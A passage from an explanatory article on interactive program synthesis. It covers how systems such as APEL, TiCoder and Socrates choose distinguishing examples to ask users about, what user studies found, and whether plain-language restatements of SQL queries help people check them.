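net_b = sales["price"] * (1 - sales["discount"].fillna(0))
```

Software can run both versions on all 10,000 rows and compare the results. If only row 5,000 has an empty discount, the results differ only in that row. The first version gives no net price, and the second gives £400. The owner can then check that row without reading either program.

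The two versions are candidate programs, each a plausible reading of the same request. Row 5,000 is a distinguishing input, an input on which two candidates give different outputs. Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, have built a method that uses such inputs. The system generates several candidates, finds a distinguishing input, shows the user the outputs and asks which is right. It then discards the candidates that gave a different output and repeats these steps until the remaining ones behave alike.

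The software looks for cases in which the candidates can't all be right, so the user doesn't have to think of a revealing case. This helps because people tend to try cases they expect to work.

### From solvers to language models

*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to build short programs without loops from a library of simple operations. One use was to find a simple equivalent of deliberately convoluted malware. The malware itself could serve as the "oracle", which supplies the right output for any input.

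A small task shows how the method works. Samanta, in *Constraint-based Search, Part II*, a set of lecture slides, describes a program that marks the position of the rightmost 0 in a binary number. Suppose the system has only the first row of this table as an example, and the operations "add one", "and" (`&`) and "not" (`~`). Two of the programs it could build are:

| Input | `~x & (x + 1)` | `(x & ~x) + 1` |
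|---|---|---|
| 0010 0000 | 0000 0001 | 0000 0001 |
| 0010 0101 | 0000 0010 | 0000 0001 |

Both programs fit the first row, but `(x & ~x) + 1` returns 1 for every input. A solver is software that searches for values satisfying logical constraints. Here it looks for a second program that fits the known examples but differs from the first on some input. The solver could return the input in the second row. The oracle gives the output 0000 0010 for that input, which eliminates the program that always returns 1. The loop ends when the solver proves that no such second program exists.

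*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) gives a general account of such methods. It allows the oracle to be a person but assumes that the oracle always answers correctly, an assumption that fits a running program better than a human user.

Any distinguishing input can eliminate a candidate, but some eliminate far more than others. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders that meet a minimum, and there is one candidate for each whole-pound minimum from £1 to £1,000. Asking whether a £999 order gets free delivery will probably eliminate only one candidate. Asking about a £500 order eliminates half of them whatever the answer, and ten questions chosen this way are enough to find the right one.

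The system must also choose its questions quickly. Le, Raza and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Program Synthesis*, say that people expect a response within one or two seconds. Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*, saved time by comparing questions on a random sample of the candidates. Their second algorithm asks fewer questions by allowing a small, bounded chance of error.

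Splitting the candidates in half works best if they are all equally likely. Language models can provide better estimates of how likely each reading is, because a reading that a model produces in 60 of 100 attempts is probably more natural than one it produces once. The models can also write candidates directly from an ordinary request, so the user doesn't have to provide an example first.

### The APEL algorithm

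*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes APEL, a system that combines these ideas. It was designed to let people who can't read SQL help label training data for AI systems. The annotators judged requests that somebody else had written, but the same algorithm could be used to question the person who made a request.

In one of their examples, the request is to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. With the database simplified to two tables, two candidates might be:

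```sql
-- name-matching query
SELECT first_name FROM students JOIN pets ON owner = id WHERE type = 'cat'
INTERSECT
SELECT first_name FROM students JOIN pets ON owner = id WHERE type = 'dog'

-- student-matching query
SELECT first_name FROM students
WHERE id IN (SELECT owner FROM pets WHERE type = 'cat')
  AND id IN (SELECT owner FROM pets WHERE type = 'dog')
```

The name-matching query lists the first names of cat owners and dog owners, then keeps the names on both lists. This is wrong if two students share a name, but the error is hard to see in the code. APEL can expose it with a tiny database in which Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat. The name-matching query returns "Alice", while the student-matching query returns nothing. Anyone who understands the request can see that no student owns both animals.

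Before anyone answers a question, APEL estimates how likely each candidate query is to be correct. The researchers gave OpenAI's Codex model 200 different prompts for each request, and the model wrote 20 queries per prompt. They discarded queries that didn't run and grouped those that gave the same outputs on 1,000 random databases. The 16 most frequent groups became the candidates, with each group's share of the queries as its prior probability.

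The annotator then sees the request, a small database and up to six different outputs in random order, along with "none of the above". Because people make mistakes, APEL doesn't eliminate the candidates that disagree with the answer. It lowers their probability using Bayes' theorem:

$$p_t(s) \propto p_{t-1}(s)\; p(r_t \mid s(i_t)).$$

Here $s$ is a candidate, $i_t$ is the database used in question $t$, $s(i_t)$ is the candidate's output and $r_t$ is the annotator's answer. The last term is the chance that the annotator gives that answer if the candidate is right. APEL initially models annotators as knowing the answer 70% of the time and otherwise choosing at random. Zhong and colleagues later estimated error rates for each annotator and each subject area.

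Suppose the name-matching query has a prior probability of 0.60 and the student-matching query has 0.40, and the annotator can choose only "Alice" or "nobody". Half of the random guesses will be right, so the chance of a right answer is $0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85$. If the annotator answers "nobody", the probability of the student-matching query becomes

$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.85}{0.40 \times 0.85 + 0.60 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.34}{0.43} \approx 0.79.$$

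To decide which database to show, APEL calculates how much each one should reduce its uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$, which is zero when one candidate is certain and one bit when two are equally likely. The expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

$$\mathrm{IG}(i_t) = H(p_{t-1}) - \mathbb{E}_{r_t}[H(p_t)].$$

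In the example, the entropy starts at 0.97 bits, and the two answers would have these effects:

| Answer | Chance of this answer | Name-matching query | Student-matching query | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.49 bits |
| Nobody | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 bits |

The average remaining entropy is about 0.59 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.38 bits. If the annotator never made mistakes, the gain would be the full 0.97 bits. A database in which no two students share a first name would give no gain, because both queries would return the same output.

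APEL asks up to three questions about a request and stops early if a candidate's probability exceeds 0.9. In the example, a second answer in favour of the student-matching query would raise its probability from 0.79 to about 0.96. A second answer against it would return both queries to their original probabilities, so a correct answer can undo the effect of a mistaken one.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are random guesses, but people who misunderstand a request may make the same mistake repeatedly. Two wrong answers in favour of the name-matching query would raise its probability from 0.60 to 0.98, and APEL would stop and choose the wrong query.

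### Finding a small database that reveals the difference

APEL still has to find a database like the one with the two Alices. A small random database will rarely contain two students with the same first name, one owning only a cat and the other only a dog. A large one is more likely to, but nobody wants to read it. APEL therefore starts with large databases and shrinks them:

1. Generate many large random databases and keep the one with the highest expected information gain.
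2. Delete a random 5% of its records.
3. If the gain falls, try up to 20 different deletions, and if all of them reduce the gain, use the one that leaves the most.
4. Repeat the deletions, then choose the most informative database found with at most 30 records.
5. Run the whole search three times, keep the best result, and remove any tables and columns that no candidate mentions.

If two databases are equally informative, APEL prefers the smaller one. Its search isn't guaranteed to find the best one. The search also tended to produce unnatural data that could confuse annotators, so the researchers had to add rules to prevent this.

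Zhong and colleagues first tested APEL on 517 requests from a benchmark called Spider, with a simulated user who always chose the output of the benchmark's own query. The table shows how often the highest-ranked query was correct.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 87% | 80% | 56% | 45% | 72% |
| One question using Spider's sample database | 98% | 90% | 83% | 66% | 86% |
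| APEL, up to three questions | 93% | 95% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| A correct query is among the candidates | 98% | 96% | 98% | 81% | 94% |

APEL asked an average of 1.8 questions and came within three points of the best result possible with its candidates. After one question, it was right 81% of the time, less often than after one question about the sample database. But the sample databases contained 33,295 records on average, and only a simulated user could work out the answers. APEL's questions about a request used about 10 records in total.

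The simulated user's answers were also perfect only when judged against the benchmark, Spider. When the researchers later examined 240 of the requests, they concluded that 61 of Spider's queries needed correcting. In those cases, a simulated user who follows Spider steers APEL towards a query that doesn't do what the request asks.

### How TiCoder chooses a test

TiCoder, a system for Python, gets its questions from a language model. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* that the kind of solver used in earlier work can't handle a general-purpose language such as Python. TiCoder's model therefore writes both candidate programs and tests, and the system runs every test on every candidate.

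Lahiri gives the example of a request to find the elements that two lists share. Three candidates might be:

```python
from collections import Counter

def as_set(a, b):
    return sorted(set(a) & set(b))

def keep_from_first(a, b):
    return [x for x in a if x in b]

def match_copies(a, b):
    return sorted((Counter(a) & Counter(b)).elements())
```

All three pass the test `common([1,2,3],[2,3,4]) == [2,3]`, so the user's answer would not help choose between them. The test `common([1,2,2],[2,2,3]) == [2,2]` is more useful because `as_set` returns [2] and fails, while the other two pass. If the user rejects the test, only `as_set` remains. If the user accepts it, the system needs another test, such as `common([2,2],[2]) == [2]`, to decide how many copies to keep.

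TiCoder gives each test a score based on how evenly it divides the candidates. If $n_{\text{pass}}$ candidates pass and $n_{\text{fail}}$ fail, the score is

$$\frac{\min(n_{\text{pass}}, n_{\text{fail}})}{\max(n_{\text{pass}}, n_{\text{fail}})}.$$

The [1,2,3] test scores 0 and the [1,2,2] test scores 1/2. The system asks the user about the highest-scoring test, and the user can answer "yes", "no" or "undefined". "Yes" eliminates the candidates that fail the test, "no" eliminates those that pass, and "undefined" eliminates none. In another version of TiCoder, the user can correct the expected output instead of only rejecting it.

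The score ignores candidates that crash, which can lead to a wasted question. For a function that calculates the proportion of zeros in a list, the highest-scoring test used an empty list. Eight candidates passed it, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The benchmark's own solution also crashes, because it divides by the length of the list, so the simulated user answered "undefined", which gave the system no information. A real user might have wanted the function to return 0, and might not have considered the empty list until asked.

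Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, tested the first version of TiCoder with Codex and a simulated user. On HumanEval, one question increased the share of correct programs by about 25 percentage points, and five questions increased it by about 54. Fakhoury and colleagues later tested more models on HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. Their simulated user took its answers from the benchmark's solution. These are the results with yes, no and "undefined" answers:

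| Benchmark and model | Correct without questions | After one question | After five questions | Correct program among 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, GPT-4-32k | 67% | 82% | 84% | 87% |
| HumanEval, GPT-4-32k | 61% | 76% | 79% | 89% |
| HumanEval, code-davinci-002 | 30% | 52% | 74% | 91% |
| HumanEval, CodeGen-6B | 11% | 15% | 30% | 44% |

With GPT-4, most of the improvement came with the first question. But the figures without questions are for a program picked at random, while the figures with questions are for the program that TiCoder ranks first. TiCoder ranks programs partly by how many of the generated tests they pass, so some of the improvement may come from the ranking and not from the user's answers.

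Fakhoury and colleagues describe these results as an upper bound on what real users could achieve. Unlike APEL, TiCoder permanently discards candidates, so one wrong answer eliminates every correct program. If a person answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will answer five questions in a row correctly only 77% of the time. Both teams also tested their systems with real people, who made mistakes.

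### Asking about behaviour in words

More recent systems often describe a situation instead of showing data. Socrates, a tool by Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, asks multiple-choice questions about how a program should behave. In their example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She has edited one photo to show what she means, but other rules would have produced the same edit. Socrates asks her to imagine a photo with three people:

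- Alice is blonde and smiling, and isn't on the far left.
- Person X is smiling and on the far left, but isn't blonde.
- Person Y is blonde, but isn't smiling or on the far left.

If the user chooses only Alice to stay unblurred, the program needs to recognise her face. If they choose "Alice and Person X", it should keep smiling faces unblurred, and if they choose "Alice and Person Y", it should keep blonde people unblurred. A program that keeps only the leftmost person unblurred would match "none of the above".

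Each question combines one precondition with several possible postconditions, and every remaining candidate must satisfy exactly one of the postconditions. Socrates searches for simple questions that divide the candidates evenly. If a question's three answers would leave 40, 30 and 30 of 100 candidates, any answer eliminates at least 60.

Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks involving tables, nested data and images, with a simulated user who always answered correctly. Socrates found the right program every time. Two older methods succeeded on 76% and 78% of the table and nested-data tasks, and a third succeeded on 86% of the image tasks. Most of these failures occurred because the older methods could ask only about a fixed set of inputs. Once the remaining candidate programs gave the same outputs on all of those inputs, the methods picked one at random, even if their outputs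 differed on other inputs.

The researchers made sure the right program was always among the candidates, so the perfect score doesn't mean that Socrates would always find what a user wants. Socrates also relies on a language model to translate its logical questions into English, and nothing formally checks the translation. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk of mistranslation negligible because the questions use a small, well-defined vocabulary.

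*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) groups candidates that give the same outputs on every input in a fixed set, then asks about the input with the greatest expected information gain. Each answer keeps or eliminates whole groups, which makes the expected gain simpler to calculate. But the system can't ask about differences that appear only on inputs outside the set.

Other systems ask about parts of the program. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) finds where the text of candidate SQL queries differs and asks which interpretation the user prefers. This avoids creating a database, but differently worded conditions can be equivalent. For example, `age >= 18` and `NOT age < 18` select the same people. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) criticises an earlier clause-by-clause method for ignoring such equivalences.

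### Mistakes that the questions miss

These methods can only choose among the candidate programs they have. After Zhong and colleagues corrected the benchmark queries for their 240 requests, APEL's candidates included a correct query for 88% of the requests, and for 69% of the hardest ones.

The pet queries show what can happen when the right program is not among the candidates. Suppose the user wants each first name listed only once. If two students called Alice each own a cat and a dog, the name-matching query returns "Alice" once and the student-matching query returns it twice. A user who has already answered "nobody" about Alice Jones and Alice Smith will now choose the single "Alice". Both answers are correct, but neither query agrees with both. In the two-answer calculation above, the answers cancel out and the name-matching query leads again at 0.60. A system that eliminated candidates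 would have none left, which would at least show that something was wrong.

Some differences don't appear on small inputs. One query might list cities with more than 50 students, while another lists cities with at least 50. Their results differ only if a city has exactly 50 students, but APEL's databases have at most 30 records. APEL might not treat the queries as separate candidates, since it merges queries that agree on 1,000 random databases. A question in words could ask about a city with exactly 50 students.

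As with the home-automation rules, comparing programs doesn't reveal a mistake that they all share. *FlexSQL* (2026) describes a request for patents in materials science, with a count of the earlier patents each one cites. The system had to decide what "earlier patents each one cites" meant in a database with 48 tables, and all the candidate queries had the same structural mistake. FlexSQL tries to avoid this by deliberately generating different plans before it writes the queries.

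Sometimes no query can answer the request. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a table that lists orchestras, the year each was founded and its recording company. The request is for the recording company that was founded first, but the table doesn't show when the companies were founded. Spider's query returns the company that records the oldest orchestra, which looks like a reasonable answer. APEL had no option for saying that the question couldn't be answered from the data, although one annotator pointed this out in a comment.

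*CONTRA* (2026) looks for choices the request leaves open before comparing programs. A language model repeatedly suggests clarifying questions, each with two plausible answers, until two rounds in a row produce nothing new. The system then looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour. This could expose a choice that every candidate program made in the same way, as long as the language model suggests a question about it.

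## Do people answer those examples correctly, and are the final plans better?

Simulated users never misread a table or get bored, so Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students to see how real people would do. None had used SQL or studied for a computer science degree. After watching a 12-minute video, the students answered APEL's questions about 240 requests. Each student answered an average of 1.84 questions per request, and the databases they saw had about eight records.

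The students chose the right output 72% of the time. The query APEL finally selected was right for 75% of the requests, while Codex's first choice was right for 59%. The table also shows how often the database experts who wrote Spider's original queries got them right.

| Source of the query | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
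| APEL with students' answers | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
| Spider's experts | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |

APEL could reach at most 88% with its candidates, so the students' answers gained 16 of the 29 percentage points available. This is a net gain, so it doesn't show how often a student's mistake made APEL drop a query that was already right.

The final queries were right slightly more often than the individual answers because APEL combined each answer with Codex's estimates and with other students' answers. On average, 2.5 students worked on each request, so APEL had four or five answers to combine. Someone using such a system alone would give it only one or two answers and would probably gain less.

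Some of the students' mistakes came from questions that required too much work, such as finding the average of eight nine-digit numbers. Others came from ambiguous requests. One was for the number of friends Kyle has, but the database had two students called Kyle. Another was for "either houses or apartments with more than 1 room", where it's unclear whether the houses also need more than one room. Some students spent a long time guessing what such requests meant. Someone answering questions about their own request would at least know which Kyle they meant. Some students also found the work boring and said they wouldn't want to do it again, even though they were paid.

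### A tie with the experts

The students and the experts both scored 75%, but the two figures are hard to compare. Two of the researchers created the correct answers by working through all 240 requests in APEL themselves. When their answer to a question disagreed with the output of Spider's query, they examined the query and corrected it if they thought their answer was clearly better. They corrected 61 queries this way, and the experts' score is the share of queries that the researchers left unchanged.

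This procedure finds the kinds of error that APEL's questions can expose. If Spider's query shared a mistake with all of APEL's candidates, that mistake probably stayed in the standard. This would inflate the experts' score, and APEL's too if APEL chose the same query. The students also had an advantage because they answered the same kind of question that the researchers had used to decide what was correct.

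As a precaution, the researchers kept Spider's query whenever a request was ambiguous and recorded a reason for each correction, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the changes. The evidence that the students improved on Codex is stronger than the evidence that they tied with the experts, because the improvement is large and Codex's only role in setting the standard was to supply the candidates.

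Many of the experts' errors were subtle. For the request "Who is the youngest person?", Spider has a query like the first one below:

```sql
-- lists one person, even if there is a tie
SELECT name FROM people ORDER BY age LIMIT 1

-- lists everyone who shares the lowest age
SELECT name FROM people WHERE age = (SELECT MIN(age) FROM people)
```

The queries give the same answer unless two people share the lowest age. When people were shown a tie, they preferred to see everyone who tied. Another request was for each singer's name and number of concerts, but the expert's query left out singers who had given none. A third was for the number of countries that are republics, but the query missed those whose form of government was recorded as "Federal Republic".

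Not all of these were oversights. Spider's creators favoured short, plausible queries because the models of the time could barely learn longer ones. The experts may have known about ties and ignored them. Their score is therefore weak evidence of how well a database expert would do if asked to handle every case properly.

### Checking tests before reading code

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, who worked at Microsoft or were doing PhDs. Each programmer had three tasks, such as finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list that should start at 0. Each task came with five programs, one correct and four with bugs that GPT-3.5 had made. The programmers had up to 15 minutes to say which program was correct, if any, and could run the code.

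They used a different assistant for each task. One showed all five programs. Another first showed two tests and asked the programmer whether each should pass, then removed the programs that didn't match the answers. The third showed only the tests' inputs, and the programmer had to supply the expected outputs.

| Measure | No questions | Judge a shown output | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
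| Task completed correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental workload (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time | 5 min 28 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 14 s |

The third assistant's 64% was not significantly better than the 40% without questions, though 15 people are too few to rule out a real improvement. Summaries that describe the result as a rise from 40% to 84% leave out this assistant. Both kinds of question significantly reduced reported workload, but the differences in time and confidence were not significant.

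Some of the improvement may have come from having fewer programs to choose from, since correct answers to the tests cut the list from five programs to three or four. Suppose that programmers either recognise the correct program or guess evenly among those listed. A score of 40% with five programs then means that they recognised it 25% of the time, and with the same ability they would score 44% to 50% on the shorter list. Unless luck played a large part, the tests must have helped in some other way to produce 84%. They may have given people a starting point for their own testing, or made the task clearer. Programmers without tests struggled to phrase their questions about one task until they came up with an example.

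The conditions favoured TiCoder. Fakhoury and colleagues chose tests that they knew would catch one or two of the buggy programs, and every initial list of programs included a correct one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often people would notice if all the programs were wrong.

Asking people to supply an output caused more mistakes than asking them to judge one. In the missing-number task, the list [1,2,4,6] should give 0. Everyone who saw the 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output said 3, presumably because they looked for a gap inside the list. This weakens the case for having people state the expected result before they see the plan's. Doing so keeps a wrong output from misleading them, but it also means they don't see a correct output that would have reminded them of the rule.

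If the suggested output had been 3, some people might have accepted that too. There is a little evidence that people can reject a wrong output. In another task, a test wrongly described "Hello_world" as two lowercase sequences joined by an underscore, and everyone who judged it rejected it. But the capital H is easy to see, unlike a forgotten zero.

A single wrong answer makes TiCoder discard the correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users must be able to skip questions they are unsure about.

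### Questions or readable programs?

Before language models could write programs from ordinary requests, many systems relied on programming by example. The user gives the system a few examples of the result they want, and the system searches for a program that fits them. As many as $10^{30}$ programs may fit, so the system has to guess which one the user means.

In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015) compared two ways of correcting a wrong guess by FlashProg, their tool for extracting data from text files. To collect the authors' names from a bibliography, for instance, the user highlights a few names, and FlashProg tries to highlight the rest. In the basic version, a user who spots an error can only give more examples.

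A second version also displayed the program in English and let users replace parts of it with alternatives from a list. A third version looked for places in the user's file where likely programs gave different results, and asked the user about them. For example, it might ask whether to extract "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards", or neither.

Twenty-nine people, most with programming experience, each completed three tasks, using a different version for each task. Mayer and colleagues had picked out 31 places in the files that were easy to get wrong, and they counted the errors at those places.

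| Result | Readable program | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors compared with the basic version | Fewer (p = 0.06) | Fewer (p = 0.01) |
| People who used the feature | 13 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Average rating for usefulness (1–7) | 4.2 | 5.4 |

The paper describes both reductions as significant, although the p-value for the first is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Errors did not differ significantly between the two features, and neither feature made people significantly slower.

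Reading the program probably didn't cause the first reduction. Fewer than half of the participants used the program display, and of the 13 who did, nine didn't report using the list of alternatives. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people with this version may just have looked at the screen for longer and spotted more errors. The English versions of the programs were also hard to follow. A correct one for the bibliography was "extract everything between first whitespace and first occurrence of Dot after CamelCase".

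Nearly everyone used the questions, which makes it more likely that they helped. The questions also directed users to their own data, so they could have revealed something like the sale with the empty discount in row 5,000 of the shop's table. People were somewhat more confident in their results after answering questions (p = 0.07), but no more willing to trust the program on other files. That caution was sensible, since a new file may contain cases for which the remaining programs give different results.

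More than 50 other people started the study but left before finishing the last task. The error counts include the tasks they finished, but the comparison could be misleading if people were more likely to give up on one version than another.

### Examples people come up with themselves

People made more errors with FlashProg's basic version, which relied on them to think of their own examples. Other studies show why thinking of examples is difficult. In *Towards Understanding Human Mistakes of Programming by Example*, Lee, Dugan and Bederson (2017) asked online workers, most with little or no programming knowledge, to teach a computer small tasks by filling in a table of inputs and outputs.

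Many examples fitted more than one rule:

| Intended rule | First example | Another rule that fits | Example that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the numbers | 1, −1 → −1, 1 | Reverse the list | 5, 2, 3 → 2, 3, 5 |
| Keep numbers not divisible by 4 | 1, 4, 5 → 1, 5 | Keep odd numbers | 2, 4 → 2 |

The last column contains distinguishing inputs, and people with only one rule in mind have little reason to look for them. But the most common mistake was leaving out an intermediate step that the system needed. Some people also typed formulas such as "Input+1" where the system expected an example.

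When the system didn't find exactly one program, one group saw only how many it had found. The other group also received advice, such as to add more examples or a missing step. The group that received advice completed 88% of the main tasks, compared with 45% for the other group. But only 30 of the 137 people who reached the main tasks finished the study, so the groups may have differed in who stayed.

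In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) asked people to give examples of six concepts, such as finding the largest number in a list. They then compared how five program-synthesis systems performed with these examples, random examples and a carefully chosen set. People's examples were typically not enough for the systems to learn the concept.

A modern coding assistant needs fewer examples because it also has the request in words. Fakhoury and colleagues compared TiCoder's questions with simply putting tests in the request. They used GPT-4-32k and the benchmarks' own tests, which are probably better than most users would write.

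| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One TiCoder question, answered by a simulated user | 82% | 76% |
| One benchmark test in the request | 78% | 65% |
| All the benchmark's tests in the request | 81% | 70% |

Asking the user one question worked better than putting a whole set of tests in the model's request, possibly because TiCoder never returns a program that contradicts the user's answer. A model given tests can still write a program that fails them. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that TiCoder chose a better example. A fairer comparison would also run the other model's programs on the user's tests.

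### Which examples teach the most?

An example can also help someone understand a plan when there is no other plan to compare it with. Alloy, a tool for checking specifications, searches for situations that a specification allows, or for counterexamples to a property the specification should have. Researchers have often argued that such tools should show minimal examples, which contain nothing that could be removed. These give the user less to read, and every detail in them matters.

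*User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (Danas, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea on about 60 students in a university logic course. The students had specified a way to free computer memory by counting how many references point to each item. This method fails when items refer to each other in a loop, because their counts never reach zero. The students looked at counterexamples and had to add a rule that excluded loops of every length.

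One group saw only minimal counterexamples, and another saw only maximal ones, which contain as much as the size limit allows. Anyone could switch back to Alloy's ordinary examples.

| Outcome | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Students at the start | 35 | 25 |
| Switched back to ordinary examples | 28 | 10 |
| Excluded all loops | 3 | 2 |
| Excluded only items that refer to themselves | 3 | 5 |

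The smallest possible loop is an item that refers to itself, so the minimal counterexamples drew attention to that case. Three students wrote a rule that fixed only that case. The maximal examples contained longer loops, but the first one also had three items that referred to themselves, which were easier to see in Alloy's diagram. Among students who stayed, 3 of 7 succeeded with minimal examples and 2 of 15 with maximal ones. Among all who started, the success rates were 9% and 8%, respectively. These numbers can't show which kind is better, but most students plainly disliked the minimal examples. An earlier series of crowdsourced studies, *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* (2016), found that minimal counterexamples helped in some cases and did harm in others.

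A minimal example can illustrate only one of the ways a plan fails, so a person may fix that case and believe the problem is solved. Showing a second example with a longer loop might prevent this, though Danas and colleagues did not test such a pair.

Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, tried adding near-misses, which are cases that a specification only just rules out. If a specification consists of rules $C_1, \dots, C_n$, software can search for a case that breaks one rule and obeys all the others:

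$$C_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg C_i \wedge \dots \wedge C_n.$$

Suppose a plan gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more. Users can see where the minimum is from two examples, a £50 order with free delivery and a £49 order without it. They would learn little about the minimum from a £200 order with free delivery.

Near-misses also help users notice when a plan is too strong, meaning that it rules out cases they want. A display of only allowed cases can expose a plan that is too weak, but it can't directly expose one that is too strong, because it leaves out the cases that the plan rules out.

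Dyer and colleagues recruited 848 people online for three puzzles, each with four hidden rules. In one puzzle, imaginary creatures sang to each other at meals, and exactly two had to be eating. Participants saw 12 or more examples in one of seven arrangements. Some saw only valid examples, one or several at a time, while others also saw near-misses labelled as invalid. All participants then judged whether eight new cases obeyed the rules.

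Showing several valid examples at once made no clear difference. People who saw near-misses tended to classify cases better in the two simpler puzzles, where the differences between arrangements of examples were mostly significant. The third puzzle, about a spaceship's route, showed no significant differences. The arrangement did not significantly affect how well people picked the true rules from a list in any of the puzzles. Near-misses therefore seem to help people more with classifying cases than with identifying the rules.

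Seven students who thought aloud said they guessed which rule a near-miss broke, then checked that no valid example broke it. A larger specification left too many possible rules to guess from, but carefully matched pairs of valid and invalid cases helped narrow them down.

The participants were trying to discover someone else's rules, whereas a person checking a plan already knows some of what they want and has to notice when the plan conflicts with that. Near-misses may be more useful for checking a plan, since recognising one wrongly excluded case is enough to show that the plan is wrong, but these experiments did not measure this.

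### When the model is usually right

Zhong and colleagues used Codex, and the programs in the TiCoder experiment came from GPT-3.5. Current models would misread far fewer of these requests, which changes what a person's answers are worth. Suppose there are two candidate programs, and the favourite has probability $p$ of being right. A person who answers correctly with probability $a$ chooses the other one. The system should switch only if

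$$(1-p)\,a > p\,(1-a), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad a > p.$$

If a person answers correctly 72% of the time, one answer should be enough to overrule a favourite program with a 59% probability of being right, but not one with a 90% probability. Overruling the 90% favourite would take three independent answers in a row against it. In that case, a system that discards a program after a single answer, as TiCoder does, would end up with the right program 72% of the time instead of 90%.

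This calculation assumes that the model's estimate is right for the particular user. A model may give a reading a 90% probability because most people would mean it, but the user may be one of the others. Someone who wants to keep only the numbers that occur once in a list knows their own intent better than any model, and will probably answer a question about [1,2,3,2,4] correctly. Their answer should count for more than a student's guess about a stranger's request. The model's guess may be better when the question is about a tie or an empty list, which the user may never have considered. The user therefore needs a way to say that they don't know.

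## Does restating the plan in plain language help?

A system can describe the plan in ordinary language instead of asking users about particular cases. The description tells users what the plan does in every case, but it has to be accurate, and users still have to work out what it implies.

How accurate it is depends partly on how the system produces it. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave people the question "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten people who used an AI tool submitted a query along these lines:

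```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM author WHERE author_name LIKE '%Adam%'
```

Each percent sign stands for any run of characters, so the query also counts Abigail Adams and Douglas Adams. It returns 39 instead of 21. Here are two restatements that a system might show:

| How the system produces it | Restatement |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules applied to the query | Count the authors whose name contains "Adam" |
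| A language model that has seen the request | This query counts the authors named Adam |

The model's sentence repeats the request instead of describing the query, so a user who compares it with what they asked for will find a perfect match. The rule-based sentence contains one odd word, "contains", which might make the user think of Douglas Adams. A language model could have written that sentence too, but it isn't guaranteed to.

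### Restatements from fixed rules

In 2009, before language models, Simitsis and Ioannidis argued that databases should "talk back" in human language so that users could verify results.

STEPS, a system that Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, built for SQL, shows how the rules work. The software first splits a query into its clauses, using the grammar of SQL. It then replaces each element of a clause with a phrase. `SELECT` becomes "Return", for instance, and `ORDER BY` becomes "Sort the records based on". Finally, it puts the clauses in the order in which the database carries them out. Take a query for the cheapest flight between two cities:

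```sql
SELECT MIN(price) FROM flight
WHERE origin = 'Los Angeles' AND destination = 'Honolulu'
```

The steps would read roughly as follows:

1. In table flight.
2. Keep the records where the origin is Los Angeles and the destination is Honolulu.
3. Return the minimum price.

The same query always produces the same steps, and every phrase in them corresponds to something in the query. The user's request is not used, so its wording cannot affect the description.

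*Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018) describes sentences built by rules as somewhat clumsy and notes that reading one for each candidate query takes time, so its system also highlights the table cells that a query uses. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) uses a language model to rephrase the rule-based steps more fluently, and to write the steps itself when the rules don't cover a query. This makes the text easier to read but removes the guarantee that every phrase comes from the query.

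A rule can also be wrong, and then it misdescribes every query it applies to. In *Speak to your Parser*, Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020) wrote 57 templates for restating queries, which cover 85% of the queries in the Spider benchmark. In one of their examples, the query lists all web browsers sorted by a count, but the restatement describes finding the browser with the largest count. The printed query may just be missing its final `LIMIT 1`, but if it isn't, the restatement is wrong.

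Even a correct rule may leave out what matters. SQLucid, a later system based on STEPS, describes combining two tables as "Merge data in table flight and table travel". This doesn't mention that an ordinary SQL join drops any record with no match in the other table. A query for each singer's number of concerts can therefore omit the singers who have given none.

### Checking a restatement by translating back

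There is little direct evidence on how often model-written restatements mislead users about a plan, but two findings are warning signs. An incorrect comment misled one participant in the DNA experiment, and comments did not, overall, help programmers judge AI-written postconditions.

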